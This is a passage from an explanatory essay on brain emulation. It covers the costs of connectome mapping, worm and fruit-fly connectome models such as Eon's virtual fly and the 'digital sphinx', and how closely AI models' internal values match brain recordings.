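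Mouse: 70 million neurons × $100 = $7 billion

H: 86 billion neurons × $100 = $8.6 trillion

No research programme could pay the second bill. To map a human brain for $10 billion, the price would have to drop to about 12 cents a neuron, and for $1 billion to about 1.2 cents, which are further falls by factors of 860 and 8,600. The price has fallen by a factor of only 165 since the worm was mapped. Another fall of that size would bring it to 61 cents, and mapping a human brain would still cost about $52 billion.

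Even $100 per neuron is probably too low for human brains at present, because mammalian neurons are large and have complicated shapes. People took about 19 minutes to proofread each neuron in the fruit fly connectome, but experts working on the human cortex sample took more than three and a half hours per neuron. A budget of $100 would pay them less than $29 an hour and leave nothing for microscopes. At that speed, proofreading a human brain would take about 150 million person-years of 2,000 working hours each.

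A human map is therefore out of the question unless software does nearly all the proofreading. Some results suggest it might. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest tracing methods have cut important kinds of error at least tenfold. E11 Bio, a research organisation, labels neurons with combinations of 18 proteins that act as barcodes, so software can recognise two fragments of the same cell across a gap. In a test on mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than a conventional single-colour method did. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost between $100 million and roughly $1 billion, or about $1.40 to $14 per neuron, and are evidently counting on the price to keep falling.

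Imaging is a bottleneck too. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at present speeds. An advanced microscope costs $500,000 to $10 million, so the microscopes alone would cost $15 billion to $300 billion.

The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes at a resolution of 10 nanometres (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Compression can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, which would still leave around 16 to 22 million terabytes. The emulation itself would be less than a 250,000th of the size of the uncompressed images, at 8,000 terabytes for the spiking model in the table. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest processing each batch of images as it arrives and then deleting it. In case a deleted detail later turns out to matter, they also describe keeping the slices on tape as a physical library, so that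 researchers could photograph any part again.

### Simulations at human scale

Several teams have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain, or nearly as many. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors. He couldn't store so many connections, so the program regenerated them whenever it needed them. One second of activity took 50 days to compute. Sandberg and Bostrom consider the method poorly suited to emulation, which has to use the connections of a real brain.

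Zanichelli and colleagues describe two later efforts. In 2021 a Japanese team simulated a cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that holds most of its neurons. The model had 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, and it ran 578 times slower than real time on 82,944 nodes of a supercomputer. The team took the numbers and densities of cells from anatomical studies but assigned the connections by a statistical rule. When they tested the model by having it control an eye-movement reflex, its main output neurons fired at rates within the range found in animals.

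The other is the Fudan University model, which has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third of the roughly 164 trillion synapses in the human neocortex alone. The researchers used brain scans to estimate how many neurons lie in each block of 3 × 3 × 3 millimetres and how likely each block is to connect with any other. An average block holds about two million neurons. On 14,012 graphics processors, the model ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time.

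The team adjusted the model until its activity resembled a person's fMRI scans, and reached a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. This result is weaker than it may appear, because an fMRI scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons and is far too slow to show spikes. If hundreds of different settings can reproduce the rhythm of three lobster neurons, an enormous number could presumably reproduce coarse scans of billions of neurons.

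Both models use simplified neurons, and nobody measured their wiring cell by cell. They are useful mainly as tests of hardware, and as such they contradict the faster of the roadmap's two trends. Under that trend, $1 million would have bought enough hardware by 2019 to run a spiking model of the human brain in real time. The Fudan team's processors must have cost far more than that and were still at least 65 times too slow.

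Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between processors, rather than the speed of arithmetic, as the main limits on simulating a brain now. They estimate that a simple model needs 15 to 30 kilobytes for each mouse neuron. If human neurons needed the same, a model of the whole brain would take up 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes. A leading graphics processor in 2025 had 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing the model would take about 4,500 to 9,000 of them. A computer of that size is expensive but possible to build, and far more attainable than the map of the brain that the model would need.

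### Timelines

In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported that scientists consider human brain emulation "likely a few decades away". It estimated that full emulations of the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly were three to eight years away, or about 2029 to 2034. The article is about the 2025 survey, which Anton Arkhipov of the institute co-wrote, so it is not independent of that survey. It gives no calculation to support "a few decades".

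The mid-century date in the roadmap is easier to check, but Sandberg and Bostrom derived it from trends in computing alone, which has turned out to be the easier part. They wrote in 2008 that they saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate immediately, but there was still no validated emulation of one in 2025.

Progress has been slow, but the task may still be tractable. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and so small a field could speed up a great deal with more money. But full recordings of a living human brain are probably out of reach, so emulating one within a few decades depends on learning to predict what neurons do from their structure and molecules. Nobody can reliably say when that will happen. The near-term forecasts for fish and flies are more informative because they can soon be checked.

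### Finding the necessary level of detail

The most serious objection to the optimists' case is that all these estimates depend on an assumed level of detail, and nobody knows which level is right. If a faithful copy needs the state of every protein, a scan that shows only the wiring can't produce one, and the computer has to be at least a hundred million times faster than one for a spiking model. Optimists who argue that copying requires only the parts and their rules have not yet specified what the parts are.

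The optimists propose finding out by experiment. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building a reference model of a small system in the greatest possible detail and then simplifying it. If removing a feature does not noticeably change the behaviour that matters, larger emulations can leave it out. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "detail-first" strategy for worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, in which researchers would collect data on wiring, molecules and activity from the same individual animals, and would also stimulate or silence chosen neurons.

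Measuring how neurons affect each other looks manageable for a fly. With 140,000 neurons, there are nearly 20 billion ways for one neuron to influence another, but only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss a proposal to measure only those pairs, around two million in total. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other. It would miss the effects of neuromodulators, so researchers would have to test for those separately.

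The strategy could also fail if nobody has thought to measure a crucial feature. Even the most detailed model would then not match the animal, and the mismatch might give no hint of what is missing. Detail that is enough for a fly may also not be enough for a mammal.

Researchers could do some of the work directly in mammals, without emulating a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest measuring the electrical behaviour of neurons in a living mouse, then using expansion microscopy to map the receptors at the synapses of the same cells. They would look for the smallest set of molecular labels that predicts how a synapse behaves. If a handful of labels were enough, scanning a mammal's brain would become a much more limited task. If no set worked, researchers would have strong reason to doubt the plan to infer function from structure, and they would know this long before paying to map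 a whole mouse brain.

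## What simulated worm and fly brains show

Researchers have built working models from the complete wiring diagrams of two animals, the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Because their connections come from real tissue, these models are the best available test of how much of a brain's activity follows from its wiring. Wiring alone has predicted neural activity poorly in the worm but surprisingly well in some circuits of the fly. Several teams have also attached such models to simulated bodies, but the lifelike movement that results is much weaker evidence of successful brain emulation than it seems.

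### The worm's 302 neurons

The first connectome of any animal was that of *C. elegans*, in 1986. Gerry Rubin, a biologist who was a student at the British laboratory that worked on it, recalls in IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the laboratory had bought a giant computer to trace the neurons. Its researchers took about two years to realise that the computer was far too weak, and then traced the neurons by hand with coloured markers on photographic prints.

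In 2024 Zhao and colleagues published a model that combines the worm's brain, body and surroundings, and their simulated worm zigzags towards a target much as a real one does. But modellers still have to estimate the strengths of the synapses. Most of the worm's neurons also send graded signals, which rise and fall smoothly, instead of spikes, so modellers cannot simply reuse the rule for a spiking neuron.

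It is harder to predict what the individual neurons do. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) note in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* that the worm's anatomical connections alone did not predict well how activity spread through its nervous system in recent recordings. They attribute this to signals that travel outside synapses, such as chemicals that drift to cells with no direct connection to the sender. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 paper that uses the worm's connectome, calls earlier attempts to model its behaviour largely unsatisfying. A worm model can therefore move convincingly even when its neurons behave differently from a real worm's.

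### From a fly's wiring to a working model

Maps of the fruit fly brain came much later. The larva's connectome includes 3,016 neurons and more than half a million connections, according to Dattaro's *How Larval Fruit Fly Brains Convert Sensory Signals to Movement*. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium completed a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Proofreading the map's first version took 33 person-years, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026).

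Shiu and colleagues turned an early release of this map, with 127,400 neurons, into a model that runs. Each neuron is a point neuron that follows the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, one of the simplest rules that still produces spikes. The neuron has a voltage, v, which rests at −52 millivolts, and a quantity g that represents its recent input:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

In the first equation, the voltage moves gradually towards a level g millivolts above rest, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. Without input, it leaks back to rest. In the second equation, the input g fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage drops back to −52 millivolts, and it cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike changes g in every neuron that the first one contacts after 1.8 milliseconds.

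The connectome determines the size of that change:

change in g = number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts × (+1 or −1)

Suppose ten excitatory synapses connect one neuron to another. A spike in the first raises g in the second by 2.75 millivolts. The input fades before the voltage can fully respond, so the voltage rises by at most about 0.43 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so a single spike would have to arrive through roughly 160 synapses to make the receiving neuron fire. A neuron usually fires only when many inputs arrive close together.

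The plus or minus sign depends on the neurotransmitter. Shiu and colleagues used a machine-learning program that predicts the neurotransmitter from a synapse's appearance. If more than half of a neuron's output sites seem to release GABA or glutamate, their model treats the whole neuron as inhibitory. It treats every other neuron as excitatory, including the 7% or so that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, although these chemicals act as neuromodulators.

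Glutamate is a weak point in the model because it can either excite or inhibit neurons in flies. When the researchers made it excitatory throughout, bitter tastes no longer suppressed the model's feeding, although they do suppress feeding in real flies.

Every neuron has the same threshold and time constants, so the model lacks the differences between cell types that a minimal emulation needs. The researchers took nearly all these values from earlier studies of flies. They adjusted only the strength of each synapse, 0.275 millivolts, which they chose by its effect on MN9, a motor neuron that helps to extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube). At this value, making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second drives MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. The model had no other training. Its neurons also stay silent until someone stimulates a few of them.

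### How well the fly model predicts

When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. They then shuffled the strengths of the connections, keeping the same mix of strong and weak ones. MN9 fired in only one of 100 shuffled versions, so the response depends on the fly's actual wiring.

The team also tested the model against living flies using optogenetics, which genetically alters chosen neurons so that light can switch them on or off. In the largest comparison, they activated 106 cell types, one at a time, and watched whether the fly lifted the part of the proboscis that MN9 controls. The model had predicted that 11 of the types would cause this movement, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of them did.

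The Human Progress website credits the model with 95% accuracy, which probably refers to this one comparison, where 101 of 106 predictions were right. But most of the cell types have no effect on the proboscis, so guessing "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect, with only one false alarm. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% without the screen of 106 cell types.

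Some of the successful predictions were new. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to food with a little salt. In the model these neurons inhibited feeding, though too weakly to stop the response to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both effects. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons contact the same cell in the circuit flies use to clean their antennae, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. Only the group with 103 activated the cell in both the model and real flies, although the synapse counts might suggest that both groups would. The simulation suggests that three inhibitory neurons cancel the other group's input, though nobody has tested this in a fly.

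The model's errors also point to biology it leaves out. A cell type called Usnea is necessary for the normal feeding response to sugar in real flies but not in the model. The team suspected that Usnea communicates through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that a wiring diagram does not show. When they suppressed a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Another cell type, Phantom, makes living flies extend the proboscis, possibly by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits feeding. The model cannot reproduce this because its neurons are silent at rest, so there is no activity to inhibit.

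In the lobster circuit, the same three neurons produced healthy or useless rhythms depending on their settings. Shiu and colleagues probably avoided this problem by asking easier questions. They asked which neurons respond and whether a motor neuron fires at all, while the lobster's rhythm depends on precise timing. They also chose circuits with well-known inputs and outputs, and they warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Wiring and predicted neurotransmitters are evidently enough for coarse answers about some of the fly's reflexes, but the study does not test whether they suffice for behaviour that depends on learning or hunger.

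### Training a model of fly vision

Modellers can try to use training to find values that a connectome doesn't provide. A team from Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and the University of Tübingen built an artificial neural network of the fly's motion vision, with connections that followed the wiring of 64 types of visual neuron, and trained it to detect moving objects in videos. This approach involves far more adjustable numbers than Shiu's model, which has one. Shiu and colleagues mention a trained network of this kind that has 734.

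The researchers wanted to find the motion detector that works the way a fly's does, not to build the best possible one, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia says in The Public's Radio's *AI met fruit fly and a better brain model emerged*. They gave the network the fly's wiring and a task, then compared the activity of its neurons with recordings from real flies, and the patterns agreed. The network correctly identified T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. Some of its other neurons also seemed to compute motion, and experimenters still have to find out whether they do so in real flies.

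A trained model can therefore still be useful for studying biology. The task required the network to detect motion but did not specify which cells should do it.

### Eon's virtual fly

On 7 and 8 March 2026, the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems announced in two posts that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. In Eon's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one, as reported in The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

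The company explained its method on 10 March in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is essentially the model by Shiu, who now works at Eon. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation with 87 joints, whose shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes information between the two:

1. Events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons. Food activates taste neurons, and imaginary dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
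2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads.
3. The program reads a handful of output neurons. Two of them steer, one sets the walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding.
4. Separate controllers turn these signals into movements of the body, which change what the fly senses next.

The video looks lifelike mostly because of the last step. Engineers had trained the controllers to imitate real flies, so the coordination of the six legs comes from that training, not from the connectome. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. But a real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord (the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord). Eon uses only a few, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The simulation also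 includes the Janelia vision network, but the company admits that this part is somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does.

Eon acknowledges that the model has no hormones, almost no learning and no internal states such as hunger, and that it leaves out the shapes of neurons and the variety of their ion channels. The company cautions against taking the result as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

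This is far more modest than "upload", and other researchers objected to the word. Turaga argues in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might produce a walking fly if attached to the body in this way. Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its model did better than a random network. It had released code for the brain, which was largely the work Shiu and colleagues had already published, but not for the link to the body. Shiu accepted that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

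The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to connect the parts, whereas the company describes hand-picked mappings and controllers that imitate flies. On either account, engineers supplied most of the connection between the brain model and the legs. The demonstration draws on feeding and grooming circuits that Shiu and colleagues had tested in living animals, but the simulated walking adds nothing to the evidence from those tests.

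### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how little a walking virtual fly proves by joining the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to a virtual fruit fly. Bingni Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington had started the project in December 2025 and rushed out a first version about two weeks after Eon's announcement.

The fly's body has 148 sensors, which report the angles of its legs and body and how fast these are changing. The researchers fed the readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons by random projection, so each neuron received an arbitrary mixture of the signals. They ignored what the neurons do in a real worm, so a cell that normally detects a smell might receive information about the angle of a leg. The activity then spread through the worm's 302 neurons. As in Shiu's model, synapse counts set the strengths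 of the connections and neurotransmitters determined whether they were excitatory or inhibitory, but the neurons passed on graded signals instead of spikes.

The only trained part was a decoder, an artificial neural network that connects the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs. It compresses the activity of the motor neurons into 16 numbers and converts these into commands for 42 actuators, the simulated motors that turn the leg joints. Brunton and colleagues trained the decoder by reinforcement learning to reproduce the leg movements of real walking flies.

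The result walked very realistically, with natural joint angles and the right coordination between legs. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

Brunton and colleagues explain that the worm's connectome served only as a source of rich, changing signals, which the decoder learned to turn into steps. They believe a randomly connected network would have worked just as well. The recorded activity could easily mislead an observer, because it rises and falls in time with the steps. It does so because the leg sensors keep feeding the rhythm of walking back into the network. The researchers call the model biologically meaningless and say it is not an emulation, since what its parts do no longer corresponds to their role in an animal.

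The journal eLife published the paper in August 2026 along with three reviews. Its editors judged the evidence for the basic claim to be solid, but the reviewers of *The digital sphinx* had reservations. One pointed out that the team never tested whether a random network would do as well. The reviewer suggested replacing the worm's connectome with a random network or a simpler system, or shuffling its connections. (Turaga's similar remark about Eon's fly is also untested.)

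Two reviewers questioned whether the model is meaningless. Worms crawl by bending in rhythmic waves, so the connectome might contain circuits for producing rhythms, which the decoder adapted to legs. If so, getting a worm's brain to control a non-rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight, might be much harder. One reviewer also asked how the researchers would have recognised a useless model if they had started with a fly's brain and connected the senses properly, since nothing about that design would have looked absurd.

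The reviewer also complained that the paper's warning was too narrow and should cover any model with many trained parameters. Respected academic models also use reinforcement learning to fill in unknown values, and their makers justify this as a stand-in for the learning and tuning that happen as an animal develops.

The missing controls make it harder to explain why the sphinx walks. They matter less for its main lesson, because one example is enough to show that a model can move like a fly without working like one. But this does not discredit every model based on a connectome. Shiu's model has no trained decoder that could make up for wrong wiring, and its response to sugar nearly always disappeared when the researchers shuffled the connections.

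### A map that includes the nerve cord

Eon's engineers had to invent much of the link to the body partly because the 2024 map covers only the brain, and the neurons that control a fly's legs are in its ventral nerve cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes how another team mapped a female's brain and nerve cord together and simulated how signals travel through the network. The team found that the sensory neurons of a body part have the most influence over the neurons that act on that same part. Much of the control of movement therefore seems to be local, and a model of the brain alone omits this local control.

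A map of the complete central nervous system of a male fly appeared on 3 September 2026, when the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology published *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. The map covers about 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million synapses. IBTimes Australia reports more than 300 million connections, probably because it counts them differently. In Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, Rubin, who worked on the map, says researchers can now compare both sexes of an animal with complex social behaviour for the first time.

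Within days, enthusiasts had posted videos in which the male fly's connectome appeared to play Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game about slashing blocks in time to music. Mineault looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations he could check do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber version said it was overtrained on one song, could not play others and made little use of what the fly "sees". In other projects, people had trained a flexible policy on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's own weights. Mineault considers the wiring irrelevant in these cases, for much the same reason as in the sphinx. He still expects the nerve cord to be very useful for simulation, because a brain model could control a body through it.

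Researchers at Janelia presented a more careful attempt in November 2026, at the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience in Washington. They had already built a virtual fly with 67 body parts and hoped to run it with a real connectome (Janelia Research Campus, *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*). *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a report in the newspaper China Science Daily, describes the new work. The team reconstructed a fly's body from high-resolution images and linked each of its 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract. They also linked thousands of bristles and other receptors to the sensory neurons that carry their signals. In the sphinx, researchers had left these connections random or given them to a decoder.

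When the team prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of descending neurons that help to adjust the gait became active. The pattern of activity resembled recordings from living flies making similar movements. When they activated these neurons while the digital fly was walking forwards, it turned.

This is a harder test than whether the fly walks well, because it concerns particular neurons that experimenters can identify in the animal. But the match covers only one group of neurons during one kind of movement. The work is a conference presentation that has not been peer reviewed, and the team had not yet released the model for others to test. Because the model relies on machine learning, outside researchers will also need to know which data it was trained on.

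### Telling an emulation from a trained puppet

A modeller can train a decoder until the simulated body moves correctly, but this does not ensure that the simulated neurons behave like the animal's. An emulation should also predict the activity of individual neurons and the effects of silencing or stimulating some of them. Researchers can distinguish an emulation from a model that only reproduces movement by testing these predictions against data that nobody used to build it.

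Interventions are especially useful because they break the pattern the model has learned to imitate. If silencing a neuron makes a real fly veer left, silencing the same neuron in a good model should make it veer left too. There is no reason to expect this of a decoder trained only on normal walking. The sphinx cannot be tested this way because a fly has no counterparts to the worm's neurons.

In a fair test, the researchers would fix every value in the model and publish its predictions before doing the experiments. They would also make predictions for the same experiments with shuffled wiring and with a random network given the same training. The score of a simple guess should appear beside the results, because 95% can be much less impressive than it sounds, as the proboscis experiment shows. If the researchers then use the results to improve the model, they need new experiments to test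 the improved version.

The table compares the fly models and the sphinx by this standard.

| Model | What its makers adjusted or trained | Evidence from outside the fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Brain model of Shiu and colleagues | One number, the effect of a synapse | 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments, and shuffling the weights nearly always removed the sugar response |
| Janelia and Tübingen vision network | Many values, through training to detect motion | Activity resembled recordings, and the known motion detectors emerged |
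| Virtual fly of Eon Systems | Mappings chosen by hand and controllers that imitate flies | None published for the link between brain and body |
| Digital sphinx of Brunton and colleagues | A decoder between motor neurons and legs | None, and no meaningful comparison with a fly's neurons |
| Janelia embodied fly | A machine-learning model linked to muscles and senses | Activity in one group of descending neurons resembled recordings, not yet peer reviewed |

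Shiu's model does best on interventions, although it has no body and the simplest neurons. Other groups have used it to identify neurons that regulate walking. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes how researchers have combined brain maps, machine learning and targeted experiments to study how flies coordinate their grooming. This work attracts less attention than a fly that plays video games, but it subjects a model to many more tests that it could fail.

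Even a perfect score in such experiments would not show that a model had copied an individual. The FlyWire map comes from one dead female, and Shiu and colleagues tested their predictions on other flies, so the predictions could hold because flies have very similar brains. Mineault notes that wiring explains much of what a fly's brain does, whereas learning shapes function much more in the mammalian cortex. A model could therefore reproduce the reflexes that flies share while containing nothing that a particular fly had learned. Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal to train an insect before scanning it would reveal whether a model lacked what that insect had learned.

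## How far current AI models resemble a brain

The worm and fly models start from the wiring of a real animal. Language and vision models start from random weights, yet some researchers believe training has led them to work partly as brains do, because their internal values can predict recordings of brain activity. Sceptics think the likeness is shallow. They argue that a model and a brain given the same sentences will show related activity regardless of how each processes them.

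Current AI models and brains differ in their parts and in how they learn. These differences favour the sceptics but don't settle the dispute, because different parts can sometimes carry out the same steps.

### One neuron against a network

A unit in an artificial neural network adds up its weighted inputs in a single step. A real neuron starts combining its inputs in its dendrites, before the signals reach the cell body. Inputs on distant branches arrive later and weaker than nearby ones, according to *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, and a branch that receives enough input can produce a small spike. In 2003, Poirazi and Mel showed that predicting the output of one pyramidal neuron, a common excitatory cell in the cortex, takes a network with at least two layers, as *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts.

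Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex would fire. They sent random spikes into the model's simulated synapses, recorded when it fired, and used the inputs and recorded firing to train networks of different sizes. The networks needed between five and eight layers to match the model well.

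The 2020 preprint by Beniaguev and colleagues describes a version of the network with seven layers of 128 units, which accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the team's own research centre, equates one cortical neuron to about 600 to 900 artificial units. An integrate-and-fire neuron, the simple kind used in Shiu's fly model, needed only one unit.

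Most of the difference came from NMDA receptors. These sit at excitatory synapses and pass more current when the surrounding membrane is already active, so nearby inputs can reinforce one another. When the researchers removed them from the simulated neuron but left the faster AMPA receptors in place, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units matched the neuron about as well as the seven-layer network had matched the original. This is a problem for emulating a brain from its wiring, because connectomes seldom show receptors.

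The true figure could be lower or higher than five to eight layers. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, because a smaller network might work as well and their training might have failed to find it. But a living neuron may be more complicated than the simulated one, and human neurons may be more complicated than those of rats. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of every depth predicted a simulated human neuron less accurately than a simulated rat neuron. Multiplying 600 or 900 by 86 billion would not give the size of an AI model equal to a brain, because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and the great majority of those have far smaller dendritic trees.

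The experiment also gives some support to the opposing view, that simple artificial units can match what neurons do if there are enough of them. A few hundred units reproduced the output of a complicated neuron, and they ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation.

### Learning, data and energy

Backpropagation gives every weight its own share of the network's error, but a synapse seems to receive much less information. In one well-studied form of synaptic learning, a connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if they fire in the opposite order. Dopamine can signal that an outcome was better or worse than expected, but it spreads to many synapses at once. Nobody has found a mechanism in the brain that gives each synapse its exact share of the error. Some neuroscientists suspect that brains approximate backpropagation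 by other means, so brains and AI models may learn in more similar ways than these differences suggest.

The timing of learning differs too. People adjust their expectations after each success or failure, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can still adapt during a conversation because its input includes the earlier text. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works very differently from human working memory, which holds about three or four items and loses them unless the person keeps them in mind.

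The two also need very different amounts of data and energy. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is perhaps 11 trillion words. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would get through about 220 million in 20 years, or roughly a 50,000th as many. By Meta's account, the version with 70 billion parameters took 7 million processor-hours to train, on chips rated at 700 watts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts:

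Llama 3.1 70B: 7 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts = 4.9 million kilowatt-hours

Brain, 20 years: 175,000 hours × 0.02 kilowatts = 3,500 kilowatt-hours

Training the model therefore took about 1,400 times as much energy as a brain uses in growing up. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because children also learn from what they see and touch, they start with a brain that evolution has shaped, and a company can copy a trained model for millions of users. Even so, a system that needs thousands of times more text to learn a language is probably not learning it as a child does. It could still end up representing the language in a similar way, and researchers try to measure this similarity with brain recordings.

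### Encoding models

An encoding model is a statistical bridge between an AI model and a brain. For language, researchers usually build one as follows:

1. They record people's brain activity while they read or listen to a text, and run the same text through the language model.
2. They take the model's internal values at one layer, x₁ to xₙ, for each sentence.
3. On most of the sentences, they fit weights that turn these values into a prediction of the activity at one place in the brain: predicted activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.
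4. They apply the same weights to sentences they had held back, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
5. They divide the result by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score that any model could reach with such noisy recordings. They can estimate it from how well repeated recordings, or recordings of other people, predict one another.

If the correlation is 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.5, the model reaches 60% of the ceiling. Some researchers square both numbers first, to express them as shares of the variation explained, and would report 36% for the same data. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

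In 2014 Yamins and colleagues found that the better an artificial network recognised objects in images, the better it predicted the activity of neurons in the part of a monkey's visual cortex that responds to objects. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, found that language models accounted for a substantial share of the explainable variation in people's brain responses to sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict those responses better, and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was among the best. Da Pelo and colleagues note that Schrimpf's team regarded such models only as simplified approximations of some aspects of the brain's processing.

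### The strongest recent scores

Some newer results are stronger. In *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, researchers used networks trained to recognise human speech to predict spikes in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys listening to sounds. The networks did better than a standard model based on the sound's frequencies at most recording sites, and at some they accounted for essentially all of the explainable variation. The predictions were also unusually fine-grained, with spikes counted in windows as short as 20 milliseconds.

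Nobody had trained these networks on brain data, so this is good evidence that learning a task can produce brain-like features. Because squirrel monkeys do not understand human speech, the networks presumably share with them a useful way of analysing sound, rather than the later steps that turn sound into words.

The match between language models and the brain appears to hold across languages and model sizes. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) used brain scans of people who listened to stories in Mandarin, English or French. In all three languages, the models' internal values predicted activity in the classical language regions and well beyond them. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, cite a 2025 finding that the match improves steadily as language models get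 larger, but that further training to follow instructions does not improve it.

The cross-lingual study casts doubt on a popular explanation for the match, which is that brains and language models both work by predicting the next word. If that were the reason, the probability the model gave each word should help to explain why some of its layers match the brain better than others. It did not, and neither did a measure of how far each layer compresses information. The researchers suggest that the scores may mostly reflect the meanings of individual words, which any system that handles language has to represent somehow.

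### Simple explanations for high scores

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* against relying too heavily on brain scores, because simple features such as the length of a sentence and its position in a passage can explain much of them.

A sentence's position matters because the signal in brain scans drifts slowly, so neighbouring sentences tend to produce similar recordings whatever they mean. If researchers fit the weights on some sentences from a passage and test them on others from the same passage, any feature that tracks position will seem to predict brain activity. A language model's internal values contain information about position and length, which raises the model's score. Researchers can avoid much of this by testing on whole passages that they left out of the fitting. They can also fit the simple features first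 and report only how much the language model improves the prediction.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied much stricter controls to three collections of recordings from people following natural speech. Each language model had to outperform meaningless substitutes, such as an equal number of random values or the model's own values shifted in time so that they no longer fitted the words, and none did. To check that the method could detect a real likeness, Jia also compared brains with brains. In one collection, the patterns from one recording session matched those from another, but in a second collection, where the comparison was between different people, the patterns failed the test.

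Jia's result is weaker evidence against language models than it sounds, because a model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings in only 35 of the 414 comparisons. This left few apparent matches to test with the controls. The data or the way of processing them may have been unsuitable for finding a match. Jia claims only that a positive score is not enough to prove that a language model aligns with the brain, which leaves open whether one can.

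### Centaur, a model of human choices

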